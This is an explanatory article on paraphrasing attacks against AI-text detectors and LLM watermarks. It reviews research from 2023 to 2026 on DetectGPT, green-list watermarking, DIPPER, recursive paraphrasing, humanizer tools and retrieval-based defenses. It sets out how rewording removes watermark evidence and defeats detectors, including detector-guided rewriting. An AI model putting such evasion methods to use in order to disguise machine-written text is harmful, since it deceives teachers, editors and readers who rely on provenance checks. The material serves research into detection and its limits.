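# Paraphrasing attacks on AI-text detectors and watermarks

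## How AI-written text is detected, and what rewording changes

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A paraphrasing attack tries to defeat the detector by running AI-written text through a second model, called a paraphraser, which rewords it while roughly keeping its meaning. In March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, two research groups reported that the attack works against the detectors of the time, but drew different conclusions. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) thought that a company could still recognise its model's writing by storing every output and searching the stored text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argued that detection gets harder in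 principle as AI text comes to resemble human text.

Both groups had plagiarism and fake news in mind, and Sadasivan and colleagues also worried that a school that trusts a detector blindly will accuse honest people. That concern remains. In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, Johnston (October 2026) reported on editors who screen submissions with imperfect detectors and on writers who say the tools falsely accused them.

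### Trained classifiers and the measurement of accuracy

The most direct way to build a detector is to train a model on labelled examples. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) described a language model that the company fine-tuned on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic. Such a classifier gives each text a score, and its operator chooses the score above which a text counts as AI-written. On a set of difficult English texts, OpenAI's classifier caught 26% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones.

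Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a model, through a detector with those error rates. The detector flags 26 of the 100 model-written essays and 81 of the 900 human-written ones, so about three in four flags are false. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy.

Falsely accusing an innocent student can do serious harm, much more than missing an AI-written essay. Krishna and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of human texts, then report the share of AI texts above that threshold (the detection rate at 1% false positives). In the university example, a 1% false positive rate would mean nine false accusations instead of 81, but Krishna and colleagues concede that even 1% is probably too high in practice.

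Earlier work more commonly used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which summarizes performance across all detection thresholds. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, explain it as the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. Suppose 5% of human writers have a style that the detector scores above every AI text, while every AI text scores above the other 95% of writers. The AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold that flags only 1% of human texts has to fall among the scores of that 5%, above all the AI texts, so the detector catches no AI text at a 1% false-positive rate.

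Non-native English writers appear to be especially likely to be wrongly flagged. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026), an opinion piece by a former developer of plagiarism software, cites a test in which seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English writers. Mitchell and colleagues had earlier cited a 2023 study that observed the same bias. A threshold that produces 1% false positives on one sample of human writing may produce a higher rate for writers who differ from that sample.

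### DetectGPT and the zero-shot approach

Classifiers also tend to learn the topics and languages of their training data along with the difference between human and machine text. When Mitchell and colleagues tested older OpenAI classifiers, the classifiers did well on English news, did worse on medical writing and failed altogether on German. A zero-shot detector avoids this problem because it needs no labelled examples. It measures statistical traces in the text, the simplest being the average probability that a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word).

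DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues built at Stanford, refines the idea with a comparison. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a successor, sums up the procedure in three steps: perturb, score, compare. First a small auxiliary model makes many slightly altered versions of the passage by blanking out short spans, about 15% of the words in all, and filling the gaps. Then the language model under suspicion computes the log probability of the original and of each altered version. The last step is a subtraction:

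d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Here x is the passage, x̃ stands for its altered versions, and p is the probability under the suspected model. If that model wrote the passage, it gave the words high probability, and the passage lies near a local peak of p. Most small changes therefore make the passage less probable, and the difference d is clearly positive. A human writer chooses words for other reasons, so changes raise the probability about as often as they lower it, and d tends towards zero.

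DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles written by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. It works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which ChatGPT's interface did not supply at the time. Accuracy fell when Mitchell and colleagues used another model's probabilities instead.

They also suggested that models that imitate people imperfectly "essentially watermark themselves implicitly", because a model's preference for its own phrasing over equally good alternatives is arbitrary by human standards.

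### The green-list watermark

A deliberate watermark strengthens that kind of bias and ties it to a rule that a detector can check. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the scheme that both March 2023 papers attacked. It requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model, since the mark enters the text during generation. Before each new token, the following happens:

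1. The program feeds the preceding token, or the last few, into a hash function (a fixed scrambling rule, which can include a secret key). The result seeds a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token and converts the scores into probabilities.
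4. The model draws the next token from these altered probabilities. That token then helps to seed the next split.

The bonus tilts the choice towards green words when many words would do equally well, but changes almost nothing when only one word fits. After "Barack", for example, the model will write "Obama" whatever its colour. The watermark therefore does little damage to the prose, but it is weak in text that leaves little choice of words, such as boilerplate or a passage the model has memorised.

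Detection does not require the language model at all. A program that has the hash function and the key recomputes the green list at every position and counts how many tokens fall on it. Someone who wrote without knowledge of the lists should hit green at a rate of about γ. The z-score expresses how far the count lies above this expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (green count − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

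T is the number of tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest calling a text watermarked when z exceeds 4, which happens by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unwatermarked texts. With half the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2, this test detected 98.4% of watermarked passages of about 200 tokens.

The watermark's false positive rate can be calculated mathematically, whereas a classifier's must be estimated from a sample of human writing. In principle, a non-native writer is no more likely to be falsely flagged than anyone else. An exception is human text that repeats the same phrase many times, because a token that is green by chance can be counted at each repetition. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. The scheme remains a standard point of reference. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) evaluates it as one of three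 representative families of text watermark, and *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses the same standardised green count.

Suppose a passage has 300 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green, so γ = 0.25. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a follow-up study by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), used this value in most of its experiments. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.25 × 300 = 75 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 × 300) = 7.5. If the watermarked model wrote 150 green tokens, then z = (150 − 75) / 7.5 = 10, which is far too high to be a plausible coincidence.

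Suppose a paraphraser then rewrites the passage at the same length, leaving 90 green tokens. The score drops to z = (90 − 75) / 7.5 = 2. For a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is about 2.33, or 93 green tokens, so the detector misses the text. The stricter threshold of 4 would require more than 105.

### What rewording does to the evidence

The count falls so far partly because the paraphrasing model gives green tokens no bonus, so a replacement token is green only at the chance rate of one in four. Changing a word can also affect the word after it. Each token helps seed the green list for the next position, so the detector computes a different list there, and the next word may no longer count as green even if the paraphraser left it unchanged.

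When the green list depends on one preceding token, the watermark survives only where two neighbouring tokens both survive. The figure of 90 green tokens corresponds to a rewording that preserves one such pair in five. Sixty tokens keep the original green rate of one half and contribute 30, while the other 240 are green at the chance rate and contribute 60. A rewording that kept each token with probability one half, independently of the others, would preserve a quarter of the pairs and leave about 94 green tokens. Lists that depend on more preceding tokens are harder for an outsider to reconstruct, but they make the watermark more fragile because one changed word disturbs several positions after it.

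Light editing weakens a watermark much less than paraphrasing does. Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked through a worst case in which half the vocabulary is green, all 1,000 tokens of a text are green, and an attacker who knows the lists alters 200 tokens as harmfully as possible. Each alteration can spoil at most two positions, so 600 green tokens remain, which still gives a z-score of about 6.3. Paraphrasing does more damage because it changes nearly every sentence, but it usually leaves some of the watermark behind. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that an attacker who doesn't know the lists removes the watermark entirely only if the new version reuses none of the original's short token sequences, which is difficult when the text contains names and set phrases.

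DetectGPT tests whether a passage lies at a peak of the suspected model's probability function by comparing it with slightly reworded versions that it generates. A paraphrase moves the passage away from the peak, to roughly where those versions lie, so the gap in probability between them shrinks. A trained classifier has to judge text in the style of the paraphrasing model, whose output may not have been in its training data. OpenAI warned that people could edit AI text to evade its classifier and that such tools can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar input.

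Paraphrasing doesn't remove a watermark if the marked model does the rewording, since the new version would carry a fresh set of green tokens. The paraphraser has to be a different, unmarked model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected in their first paper that an attacker with an equally good unmarked model has no reason to use the marked one. In their view, the attacker must therefore use a weaker paraphraser and accept less fluent text. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that the marked model may be stronger or specially trained for the task, so the attacker benefits from using it to produce the content and a weaker model only to reword it. The case for the attack depends on how much the wording suffers, which has to be tested by experiment. Rewriting a good paragraph is plausibly easier than composing one, which favours the attacker.

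Missing a paraphrased text is also arguably not an error. A watermark detector and DetectGPT both test whether one particular model wrote a text, and after paraphrasing, strictly speaking, another model did. Krishna and colleagues grant that this argument has merit, but reply that a detector is of little use to a teacher if any rewording defeats it. Their reply seems right for the purposes people have in mind, since a student who hands in a reworded ChatGPT essay still hasn't written it.

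### What counts as a paraphrase

A paraphrasing attack matters only if it preserves the text's meaning, because anyone can evade a detector by substituting a different text. Krishna and colleagues take their definition of a paraphrase from linguistics. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy explain that the logical definition requires strictly equivalent meaning, while linguists accept approximate equivalence and speak of "quasi-paraphrases". The looser definition applies here.

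Krishna and colleagues measure how similar two texts are in meaning with P-SP, from *Paraphrastic Representations at Scale* (Wieting, Gimpel and colleagues, 2021). P-SP assigns each word piece a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averages the embeddings over the whole text. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their averages, which is 1 when the averages point in the same direction. Wieting and colleagues trained the English version on about 26 million pairs of paraphrases, adjusting the embeddings until true pairs scored higher than mismatched ones by a set margin.

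Krishna and colleagues based their similarity threshold on foreign novels that exist in more than one English translation. Two translators' versions of the same paragraph score 0.76 on average, while random pairs of paragraphs from the same book score 0.09. The researchers count a paraphrase as approximately preserving an AI text's meaning if it scores above 0.76, which makes it closer to the original than two human translations typically are to each other.

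P-SP is a sensible standard, but it uses an average that ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" receive a perfect similarity score. It can confirm that a paraphrase covers the same subject in related words, but it can fail to detect a reversed claim. Both March 2023 groups also had people rate samples of the paraphrases.

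## The case that paraphrasing defeats detection

### DIPPER, a paraphraser for whole passages

Most paraphrasing models in early 2023 worked on one sentence at a time. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 25 papers on such models and found only three that mentioned handling more than one sentence, and none that used the surrounding text. A model that sees a sentence alone cannot determine whom "he" refers to or merge two short sentences into one. These are serious limitations for disguising an essay, so the researchers built their own paraphraser, DIPPER (from "discourse paraphraser").

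Krishna and colleagues took their training data from the same collection of retranslated novels they used for the similarity threshold. They matched the sentences in two translators' versions of a paragraph and shuffled a few neighbouring sentences from one of them. Using 6.3 million pairs made this way, they trained an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model that converts one text into another, to turn the shuffled sentences into the other translator's wording. The model also received the surrounding text and two numbers that recorded how much the versions differed in vocabulary and order. Users of the finished paraphraser can set these numbers to control how much it changes the words and their order, which matters to an attacker who wants to change a text just enough to escape detection.

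### One round of paraphrasing

For the main test, Krishna and colleagues took 3,000 two-sentence openings from Wikipedia and had three language models continue each for 300 tokens. The models were GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), OPT-13B (13 billion) and GPT-3.5 (175 billion). They then used DIPPER to reword every continuation once, without feedback from the detectors. They set each detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on the human-written continuations of the same openings.

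On the GPT-2 XL texts, the heaviest rewording tested cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% and the watermark detector's from 100% to 57.2%. The lightest rewording cut DetectGPT's rate to 28.7%, but the watermark detector still caught 97.1% of the texts. The table gives the percentage of AI texts that each detector, including the commercial detector GPTZero, caught before and after the heaviest rewording.

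| Detector | GPT-2 XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100 → 57.2 | 99.9 → 52.8 | not tested |
| DetectGPT | 70.3 → 4.6 | 14.3 → 0.3 | 0 before any attack |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6 → 14.8 | 11.3 → 10.0 | 30.0 → 15.6 |
| GPTZero | 13.9 → 1.2 | 8.7 → 1.0 | 7.1 → 1.8 |

Many of the detection rates were very low before paraphrasing, so the attack could not lower them much. GPTZero caught only about one in seven of the original GPT-2 XL texts, and DetectGPT caught a similar share of the OPT-13B texts. On GPT-3.5, DetectGPT caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate, so Krishna and colleagues had to allow 20% false positives to show any effect of the attack. At that rate, detection fell from 26.5% to 4.5%.

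The effect also depended on the kind of text. Paraphrasing cut the detection rate of OpenAI's classifier by about half on GPT-3.5's Wikipedia continuations. In a second task, where the models wrote long answers to questions, the rate for GPT-3.5 fell only from 40.5% to 38.1%. With lighter paraphrasing, the classifier detected 43.1% of those answers, slightly more than with no paraphrasing.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than readers might take from its headline numbers. DetectGPT collapsed on a small and already old model, while the watermark, which Krishna and colleagues call the most resilient of the detectors, lost much but not all of its detection rate. A 57% chance of detection is still a high risk for a student, but it is a weak result for a university, because a threshold strict enough for accusations of cheating would catch fewer students.

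### Repeated rounds

Sadasivan and colleagues tried to remove the rest of the watermark by recursive paraphrasing, running the paraphraser repeatedly on its own output. They gave language models the first 300 tokens or so of 1,000 news articles and had them write the next 300. The articles' real continuations served as the human texts. On watermarked output from OPT-13B, one round of DIPPER cut the detection rate from 99.8% to 80.7% at a 1% false positive rate. Two rounds cut it to below 50%, and five to below 20%.

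One round lowered the detection rate less here than in Krishna and colleagues' test of the same model, where it fell to 52.8%. But the rate was still 96.2% after their lightest rewording, so the gap between the two papers may only reflect how strongly each group reworded the text, or the difference between news and Wikipedia. The attack also works without a specialised paraphraser. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a general chat model, lowered the rate to 54.6% in one round, although further rounds gave less consistent gains than DIPPER's.

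Sadasivan and colleagues used a much weaker attack on detectors that do not rely on a watermark. A T5 paraphraser with 222 million parameters reworded news text from GPT-2 Medium once, sentence by sentence. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.598, not far above guessing. RoBERTa-Large, a classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2's output, was affected much less. Its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 100% to about 92%, and to about 80% when the attacker could query the detector repeatedly.

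In their introduction, Sadasivan and colleagues report much larger drops for the same two detectors, to an AUROC of 0.252 for DetectGPT and a detection rate of 60% for the classifier. They do not say there which model wrote the texts or which paraphraser reworded them. The figures from the GPT-2 Medium experiment are safer to rely on because the experimental setting is known.

Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that trained detectors had seen the human news articles, or similar ones, during training, which may partly explain why the classifier did well on news. When GPT-2 Medium wrote about subjects such as marketing and cybersecurity instead, RoBERTa-Large caught only 0.6% of its texts before any attack.

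Another experiment used a larger model, Llama-2-13B, and paraphrased its output with Llama-2-7B. A simple detector based only on the average probability of the tokens caught 99.2% of the original texts, 65.2% after one round of paraphrasing and 47.6% after five. RoBERTa-Large's detection rate fell from 64.8% to 52.4% after five rounds. Most of the simple detector's decline came in the first round, and extra rounds seem to matter mainly against watermarks, where each rewrite replaces more of the remaining green tokens.

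### How much of the meaning survives

Krishna and colleagues had rejected the idea of feeding DIPPER its own output, explaining in a footnote that it would cause "excessive semantic drift", but Sadasivan and colleagues maintain the loss of quality is slight. Both groups asked people to compare paraphrases with the originals on the same scale, where 5 means approximately equivalent and 4 means some minor factual details differ.

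Three English teachers or editors rated 60 pairs for Krishna and colleagues, and 81% of their ratings were 4 or 5. The share was 95% for the lightest change of vocabulary and 70% for the heaviest. None of these paraphrases were reordered, but those behind the headline detection rates of 4.6% and 57.2% were. The human ratings therefore support only the results without reordering. With the heaviest change of vocabulary, those results show that DetectGPT still caught 8.7% of the GPT-2 XL texts and the watermark detector caught 68.9%. The reordered texts were checked only with an automatic similarity score, which 94% of them passed but which ignores word order.

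Sadasivan and colleagues recruited online workers to rate DIPPER's output from all five rounds, with three workers for each paraphrase. About 70% of the ratings for content were 4 or 5. (They report 77% in their introduction, which matches the second round alone.) That share fell from 70% in the first round to 61% in the fifth. But the study used only 20 source passages, so each round received fewer than 60 ratings, and the drop amounts to about five ratings, which could easily be chance. The low ratings are clearer evidence of drift. No rater in the first round gave a 2, the score for a paraphrase that keeps the topic but loses most of the information, but 17.5% of the ratings in the fifth round were 2s.

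Paraphrasing can change the facts in a passage. Sadasivan and colleagues give an example in which DIPPER paraphrases an invented news story about surgeons removing a patient's appendix. In DIPPER's version, they remove "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths". Such errors would matter a great deal in a fake news article meant to look credible, but less in spam.

Sadasivan and colleagues also ran an automatic test on 200 passages from a reading-comprehension benchmark. After five rounds of paraphrasing, a language model's accuracy on questions about the passages fell from 97% to 95.5%. This is weaker support than it looks, because the model was given the correct answer with the passage and only had to confirm that it matched, which is easier than finding the answer in the text.

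In the 2023 evidence, paraphrasing changed the meaning of a minority of passages and left the content of most roughly intact. An attacker can also repair a bad paraphrase by hand, as Sadasivan and colleagues point out. Someone who has read the original would notice a serious change in meaning.

Commercial tools called "humanizers" now offer the same service, and their errors are easier to count. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived when 11 such tools rewrote a set of AI-written texts in October 2026. Twenty of the texts contained at least one such detail, and each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of those texts. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were sample sentences or terms whose rewording did no harm. But ten of the 11 tools also altered numbers or names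 in at least a fifth of the texts that contained any.

Evasion does not seem to require these errors. Across the 11 tools, Wang and colleagues found no reliable relation between keeping details and escaping detection. When they tested an open 12-billion-parameter humanizer on text from US federal agencies, it kept at least 97% of the numbers and names. Loss of meaning is therefore a bigger obstacle for careless users than for careful ones.

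### Detectors since 2025

Newer detectors have made plain paraphrasing less effective. RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphraser to recognise reworded text. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, scores a text by comparing the predictions of two closely related language models. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* that plain paraphrasing raised the detection rate at 1% false positives by 8.57% for RADAR and 15.03% for Fast-DetectGPT. But they also found that rewriting guided by a detector cut the detection rate by an average of 87.88% across several kinds of detector.

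Rewording can backfire because the paraphraser is itself a language model with its own patterns of wording. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small model lightly reworded ChatGPT's answers, and the AUROC of every detector tested stayed the same or rose. Heavier rewriting lowered the share of texts that the detectors flagged, but on one of the two datasets no detector's AUROC fell below 0.857.

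A detector's AUROC can rise, however, even as it catches fewer AI texts at a low false positive rate. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) ran nine detectors on texts from 2024 that DIPPER had reworded once. AUROC rose for five, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at 1% false positives. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. Paraphrasing had made the AI texts more alike, so the least suspicious ones now looked more suspicious than most human writing, but some of the most suspicious ones fell below the 1% threshold.

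Fast-DetectGPT also did worse in this test, dropping from 69% to 59% in one version, whereas Cheng and colleagues had seen a gain. The two studies used different texts and probably different paraphrasers, so one figure is unlikely to capture the effect of paraphrasing in general. Shill and Nandi conclude that only "incidental" paraphrasing, done with a tool not built to evade detectors, has stopped working.

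They also paraphrased the human texts, which most earlier studies had not done. At the threshold that flagged 1% of the original human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased ones and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. A person who writes an essay and then polishes it with a paraphrasing tool therefore runs a much higher risk of being falsely accused.

Tools designed for evasion lower detection rates further. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, reviewed 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and tested detectors on student-style essays rewritten by the better ones. At a 5% false positive rate, GPTZero's detection rate dropped from 99.7% to 60.0% and Binoculars' from 94.2% to 28.2%. Their own detector, trained partly on humanized text, dropped from 100% to 98.3%. All three researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection, so they had an interest in this outcome.

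Masrour and colleagues' result still shows that a trained classifier can learn to recognise rewritten text, though it then wrongly flags more human writing. At its default threshold, a version trained without humanized examples caught 73% of the humanized essays and wrongly flagged 0.27% of the human ones. The version trained with them caught 97% and wrongly flagged 3.4%. At those rates, a university checking 1,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about three with the first version and 34 with the second. Masrour and colleagues also ran DIPPER on 200-token texts carrying SynthID, Google's watermark, and detection at 1% false positives fell from 66.5% to 1.5%.

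Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, likewise found Binoculars fragile. They ran 201 AI texts through one commercial humanizer and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Binoculars fell from 0.750 to 0.553. A RoBERTa classifier they trained fell from 0.759 to 0.659, although they describe this as almost no degradation. A detector combining both with simple features such as sentence length scored highest before the attack, at 0.806, and fell to 0.672. The ranking is tentative because the study used only one humanizer and so few texts, and F1 does not show how many honest writers each detector would wrongly flag at a fixed threshold.

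The most optimistic reading of recent results on detection comes from *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025), a benchmark of repeated paraphrasing. It starts from 16,233 human-written texts and adds AI-written counterparts, human paraphrases, and AI paraphrases of one and three rounds. Zha and colleagues ran 11 detectors on five tasks, such as telling original human text from AI text after three rounds of paraphrasing. On this task, RADAR reached an AUROC of 0.909 when picking the AI text out of a pair, almost the same as on unparaphrased AI text (0.910). The researchers conclude that this form of evasion remains detectable.

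At a 1% false-positive rate, however, RADAR caught only 14% of the paraphrased AI texts when they were presented in pairs and 6% when they were presented alone. It did no better on the unparaphrased ones. Most of the other detectors performed close to chance throughout. The benchmark consists of single sentences, which give a detector very little evidence, so the low rates may not apply to essays. Still, they mean that the high AUROC doesn't show the detector is reliable enough to support an accusation.

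Krishna and colleagues found that detectors could be weak even before any attack, and this weakness has reappeared with newer models. Wang and colleagues had language models restate 92 human passages from US federal agencies in typical AI prose, then ran the results through the open humanizer. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR had AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.69 on the humanized versions. But Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did even worse on the AI versions before humanizing, at 0.54 and 0.57. Both scored below 0.4 on the passages restated by models from 2026, meaning they usually rated the human original as more machine-like. These AI texts were rewrites of human prose in a deliberately stiff style, so the detectors might do better on text that a model composes freely.

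Wang and colleagues got considerably better results by asking Jev, a general-purpose model that returns a probability for each of several options, whether a person or an AI had produced each text. Jev reached an AUROC of 0.86 on the humanized versions and caught 57% of them at a 5% false positive rate. When they flagged every text that Jev rated as more likely AI than human, they wrongly flagged 24% of the human originals.

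## The case that detection survives: stored outputs and longer texts

Most of the detectors described so far classify a text by its wording, which is what a paraphraser changes. Krishna and colleagues proposed checking the content instead. A company that runs a language model would store every text the model generates. When a teacher submits a suspicious essay, the company would search the store for the most similar text and flag the essay if the similarity exceeded a threshold. An unaltered output always matches its own stored copy, even if it reads like human writing.

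### Searching the store

Krishna and colleagues searched the stored texts in two ways. One method compares P-SP embeddings, which they also used to check whether paraphrases kept their meaning. The other uses BM25, a standard search-engine formula that ranks stored texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The table gives the percentage of texts each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate, after DIPPER's heaviest rewording of long answers to questions. The smaller store held 3,000 answers from the model under test, and the larger one held 9,000 from all three models.

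| Detector | GPT-2 XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, 3,000 stored texts | 97.8 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| BM25, 9,000 stored texts | 95.2 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| P-SP, 3,000 stored texts | 87.7 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| P-SP, 9,000 stored texts | 75.4 | 76.4 | 84.6 |
| Green-list watermark | 55.8 | 51.4 | not tested |
| OpenAI's classifier | 32.7 | 21.6 | 38.1 |

The word search beat the comparison of meanings (P-SP), which suggests that even heavy paraphrases keep many of the original's distinctive words. P-SP also lost more accuracy when the store held several models' answers to the same question. This matters for schools because a whole class may give the same assignment to the same chatbot. The more answers the store holds, the more likely a student's own essay is to resemble one of them.

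Krishna and colleagues call this first test "more of a toy experiment", since a popular chatbot answers millions of queries a day. They ran a larger test on 15 million passages that a fine-tuned T5 model had written in the style of Project Gutenberg books, and another 15 million in the style of Wikipedia. BM25 caught 97.3% of the paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, the detection rate fell by one percentage point for books but by almost ten for Wikipedia.

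ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month in 2023. If the Wikipedia detection rate kept falling by ten points with every fifteenfold increase in stored texts, a search of 2 billion texts would catch a little over 60% of paraphrases. Only a large provider could easily check this rough extrapolation, since Krishna and colleagues estimate that collecting a billion ChatGPT answers would cost $1 million. They expect better search methods to slow the decline, and suggest that teachers could limit a search to the weeks in which students had the assignment. Storage is a smaller problem, since they put ChatGPT's monthly output at five terabytes, about what a portable hard disk holds.

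Retrieval also works poorly on short texts. With 2 million stored passages, BM25 caught less than a quarter of the paraphrases when the query was only about 20 tokens long. The detection rate rose steeply with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens, so the method suits essays and articles better than comments or short answers.

### Privacy, gaps and false accusations

Sadasivan and colleagues object that storing people's conversations with a chatbot could seriously harm their privacy. Even a detector that answers only yes or no can leak information, because someone who guesses the contents of a private letter could check whether the model had written anything like it. Krishna and colleagues concede the risk and list precautions in an appendix. The provider could restrict the detector to trusted users such as teachers, limit the number of queries and remove personal details from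 the stored texts.

They also argue that detection justifies temporarily overriding a user's right under European law to have data deleted. This is their least convincing answer, because the provider would have to keep the conversations of everyone who asked for deletion to catch the few who cheat. They point out that OpenAI already kept conversations for 30 days after users opted out, but a 30-day store would miss an essay that a student generated in September and handed in at Christmas.

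A provider can search only its own outputs, so a teacher would have to ask every company separately. Nobody keeps a central record of what people generate with open models on their own computers. Krishna and colleagues reply that watermarks have the same gap, since the user of an open model can leave the watermark out, and that most major providers offered their models only through their own services. Still, a student who uses an open model escapes both retrieval and watermarking without paraphrasing anything.

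Repeated paraphrasing weakens retrieval too. Sadasivan and colleagues report that their recursive attack, which runs up to five rounds, lowered retrieval's accuracy from 100% to below 60%. In an appendix, Krishna and colleagues consider an attacker who keeps adjusting a text until the detector passes it. They argue that because only the provider can run the search, it can limit queries and look for suspicious patterns among them. These measures don't stop someone who paraphrases five times and never consults the detector. The main drawback for that person is that the text gradually loses meaning, which human raters noticed by the fifth round.

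The search can also flag an honest writer's work as AI-generated. Suppose a student writes an essay, asks a chatbot to reword it, dislikes the result and hands in the original. The original will closely match the reworded version in the store. A malicious classmate could produce the same match by pasting someone else's essay into the chatbot.

Krishna and colleagues discuss only a related case, in which a model recites a human text such as the Gettysburg Address from memory. They suggest that the provider search the model's training data as well as its stored outputs, and treat a text found in both as memorized. This wouldn't clear a student who wrote a new essay and had the model reword it, because the essay isn't in the training data. The provider could also store users' prompts and check whether the student entered the essay before the model produced the rewording. But Krishna and colleagues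 suggest searching prompts and outputs together, to catch people who generate a long text piece by piece. Unless the provider kept the two apart, the student's essay would then match the stored copy of itself. A match proves only that a similar text passed through the model, not that the model composed it.

### How much text a watermark needs

In their follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared retrieval with the green-list watermark. When GPT-3.5 or DIPPER reworded a whole text, retrieval matched or outperformed the watermark. It did worse when the researchers pasted fragments of AI text into a longer document, because the surrounding text made the document less similar to anything in the store. They prefer the watermark mainly because the small excess of green tokens that usually survives a paraphrase becomes statistically significant over enough text.

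Let ε be the remaining excess relative to chance, so that a paraphrase of T tokens contains γT(1 + ε) green tokens on average. Putting this count into the formula for the z-score gives

z = εγT / √(γ(1−γ)T) = ε√(γT / (1−γ))

and solving for the length gives

T = z²(1−γ) / (ε²γ)

In the earlier example, a quarter of the vocabulary was green and the paraphrase had 30% green tokens, so ε = 0.2. At 300 tokens, the z-score is 2. With four times as much text, the same share yields 360 green tokens, compared with the 300 expected by chance, and the z-score doubles to 4. Halving ε quadruples the length needed to reach a z-score of 4, from 1,200 to 4,800 tokens.

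Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this on text from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Before any attack, the watermark detector's AUROC was above 0.999. After one paraphrase, it stayed above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600. The paraphrasers also shortened the texts, with GPT-3.5 cutting 600-token passages to about 300 tokens on average, so paraphrasing removed some evidence of the watermark as well as diluting it.

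A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can still miss most paraphrases at a low false positive rate. For example, if 300-token paraphrases average 30% green tokens and each token is an independent draw, the AUROC is about 0.92, but only about 38% of the paraphrases contain the 93 green tokens required at a 1% false positive rate. Catching 90% of them at that rate would require about 1,000 tokens. The formula for T also underestimates the length needed for reliable detection, because it gives the length at which an average paraphrase reaches the threshold, and about half of all paraphrases fall below the average.

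This explains part of the apparent conflict with Sadasivan and colleagues, who found that recursive paraphrasing cut the watermark's detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% on passages of about 300 tokens. They measured the share of texts detected at a 1% false positive rate, while Kirchenbauer and colleagues mainly reported AUROC. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also paraphrased each text only once and used DIPPER at moderate strength.

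Further rounds of paraphrasing shrink ε, and the length needed for detection grows in proportion to 1/ε². In the example, the first paraphrase preserved one in five pairs of neighbouring tokens. If a second round preserved one in five of the remaining pairs, the share of green tokens would drop to 26% and ε to 0.04, and a z-score of 4 would require 30,000 tokens, a third of a novel. Real paraphrasing probably removes the watermark more slowly, because the same names and phrases tend to survive every round. Still, no student essay is long enough to make up for a loss that large.

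Kirchenbauer and colleagues also asked 14 graduate students to remove the watermark by hand while keeping the meaning and length, with $100 gift certificates for the best. The students removed more of it than either machine did, but the detector still flagged their rewrites after about 800 tokens (500 words) on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It flagged two students' rewrites after about 250 tokens, while one skilled paraphraser didn't submit enough text for detection. By the formula, a z-score of 4 at 800 tokens corresponds to about 31% green tokens, close to the running example.

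The study's design favoured the detector in two ways. The students started from an unusually strong watermark, with a bonus of 4 instead of 2, in passages chosen for z-scores above 9. A watermark this strong made the answers less appealing to readers, who preferred the unwatermarked answer in 109 of 177 comparisons. The researchers also pooled each student's passages, so 800 tokens would usually span more than one answer. A teacher with a single short essay has less text to test. Pooling is more realistic for a spam network or a site that publishes machine-written news, where an investigator can combine hundreds of posts, provided they come from one source.

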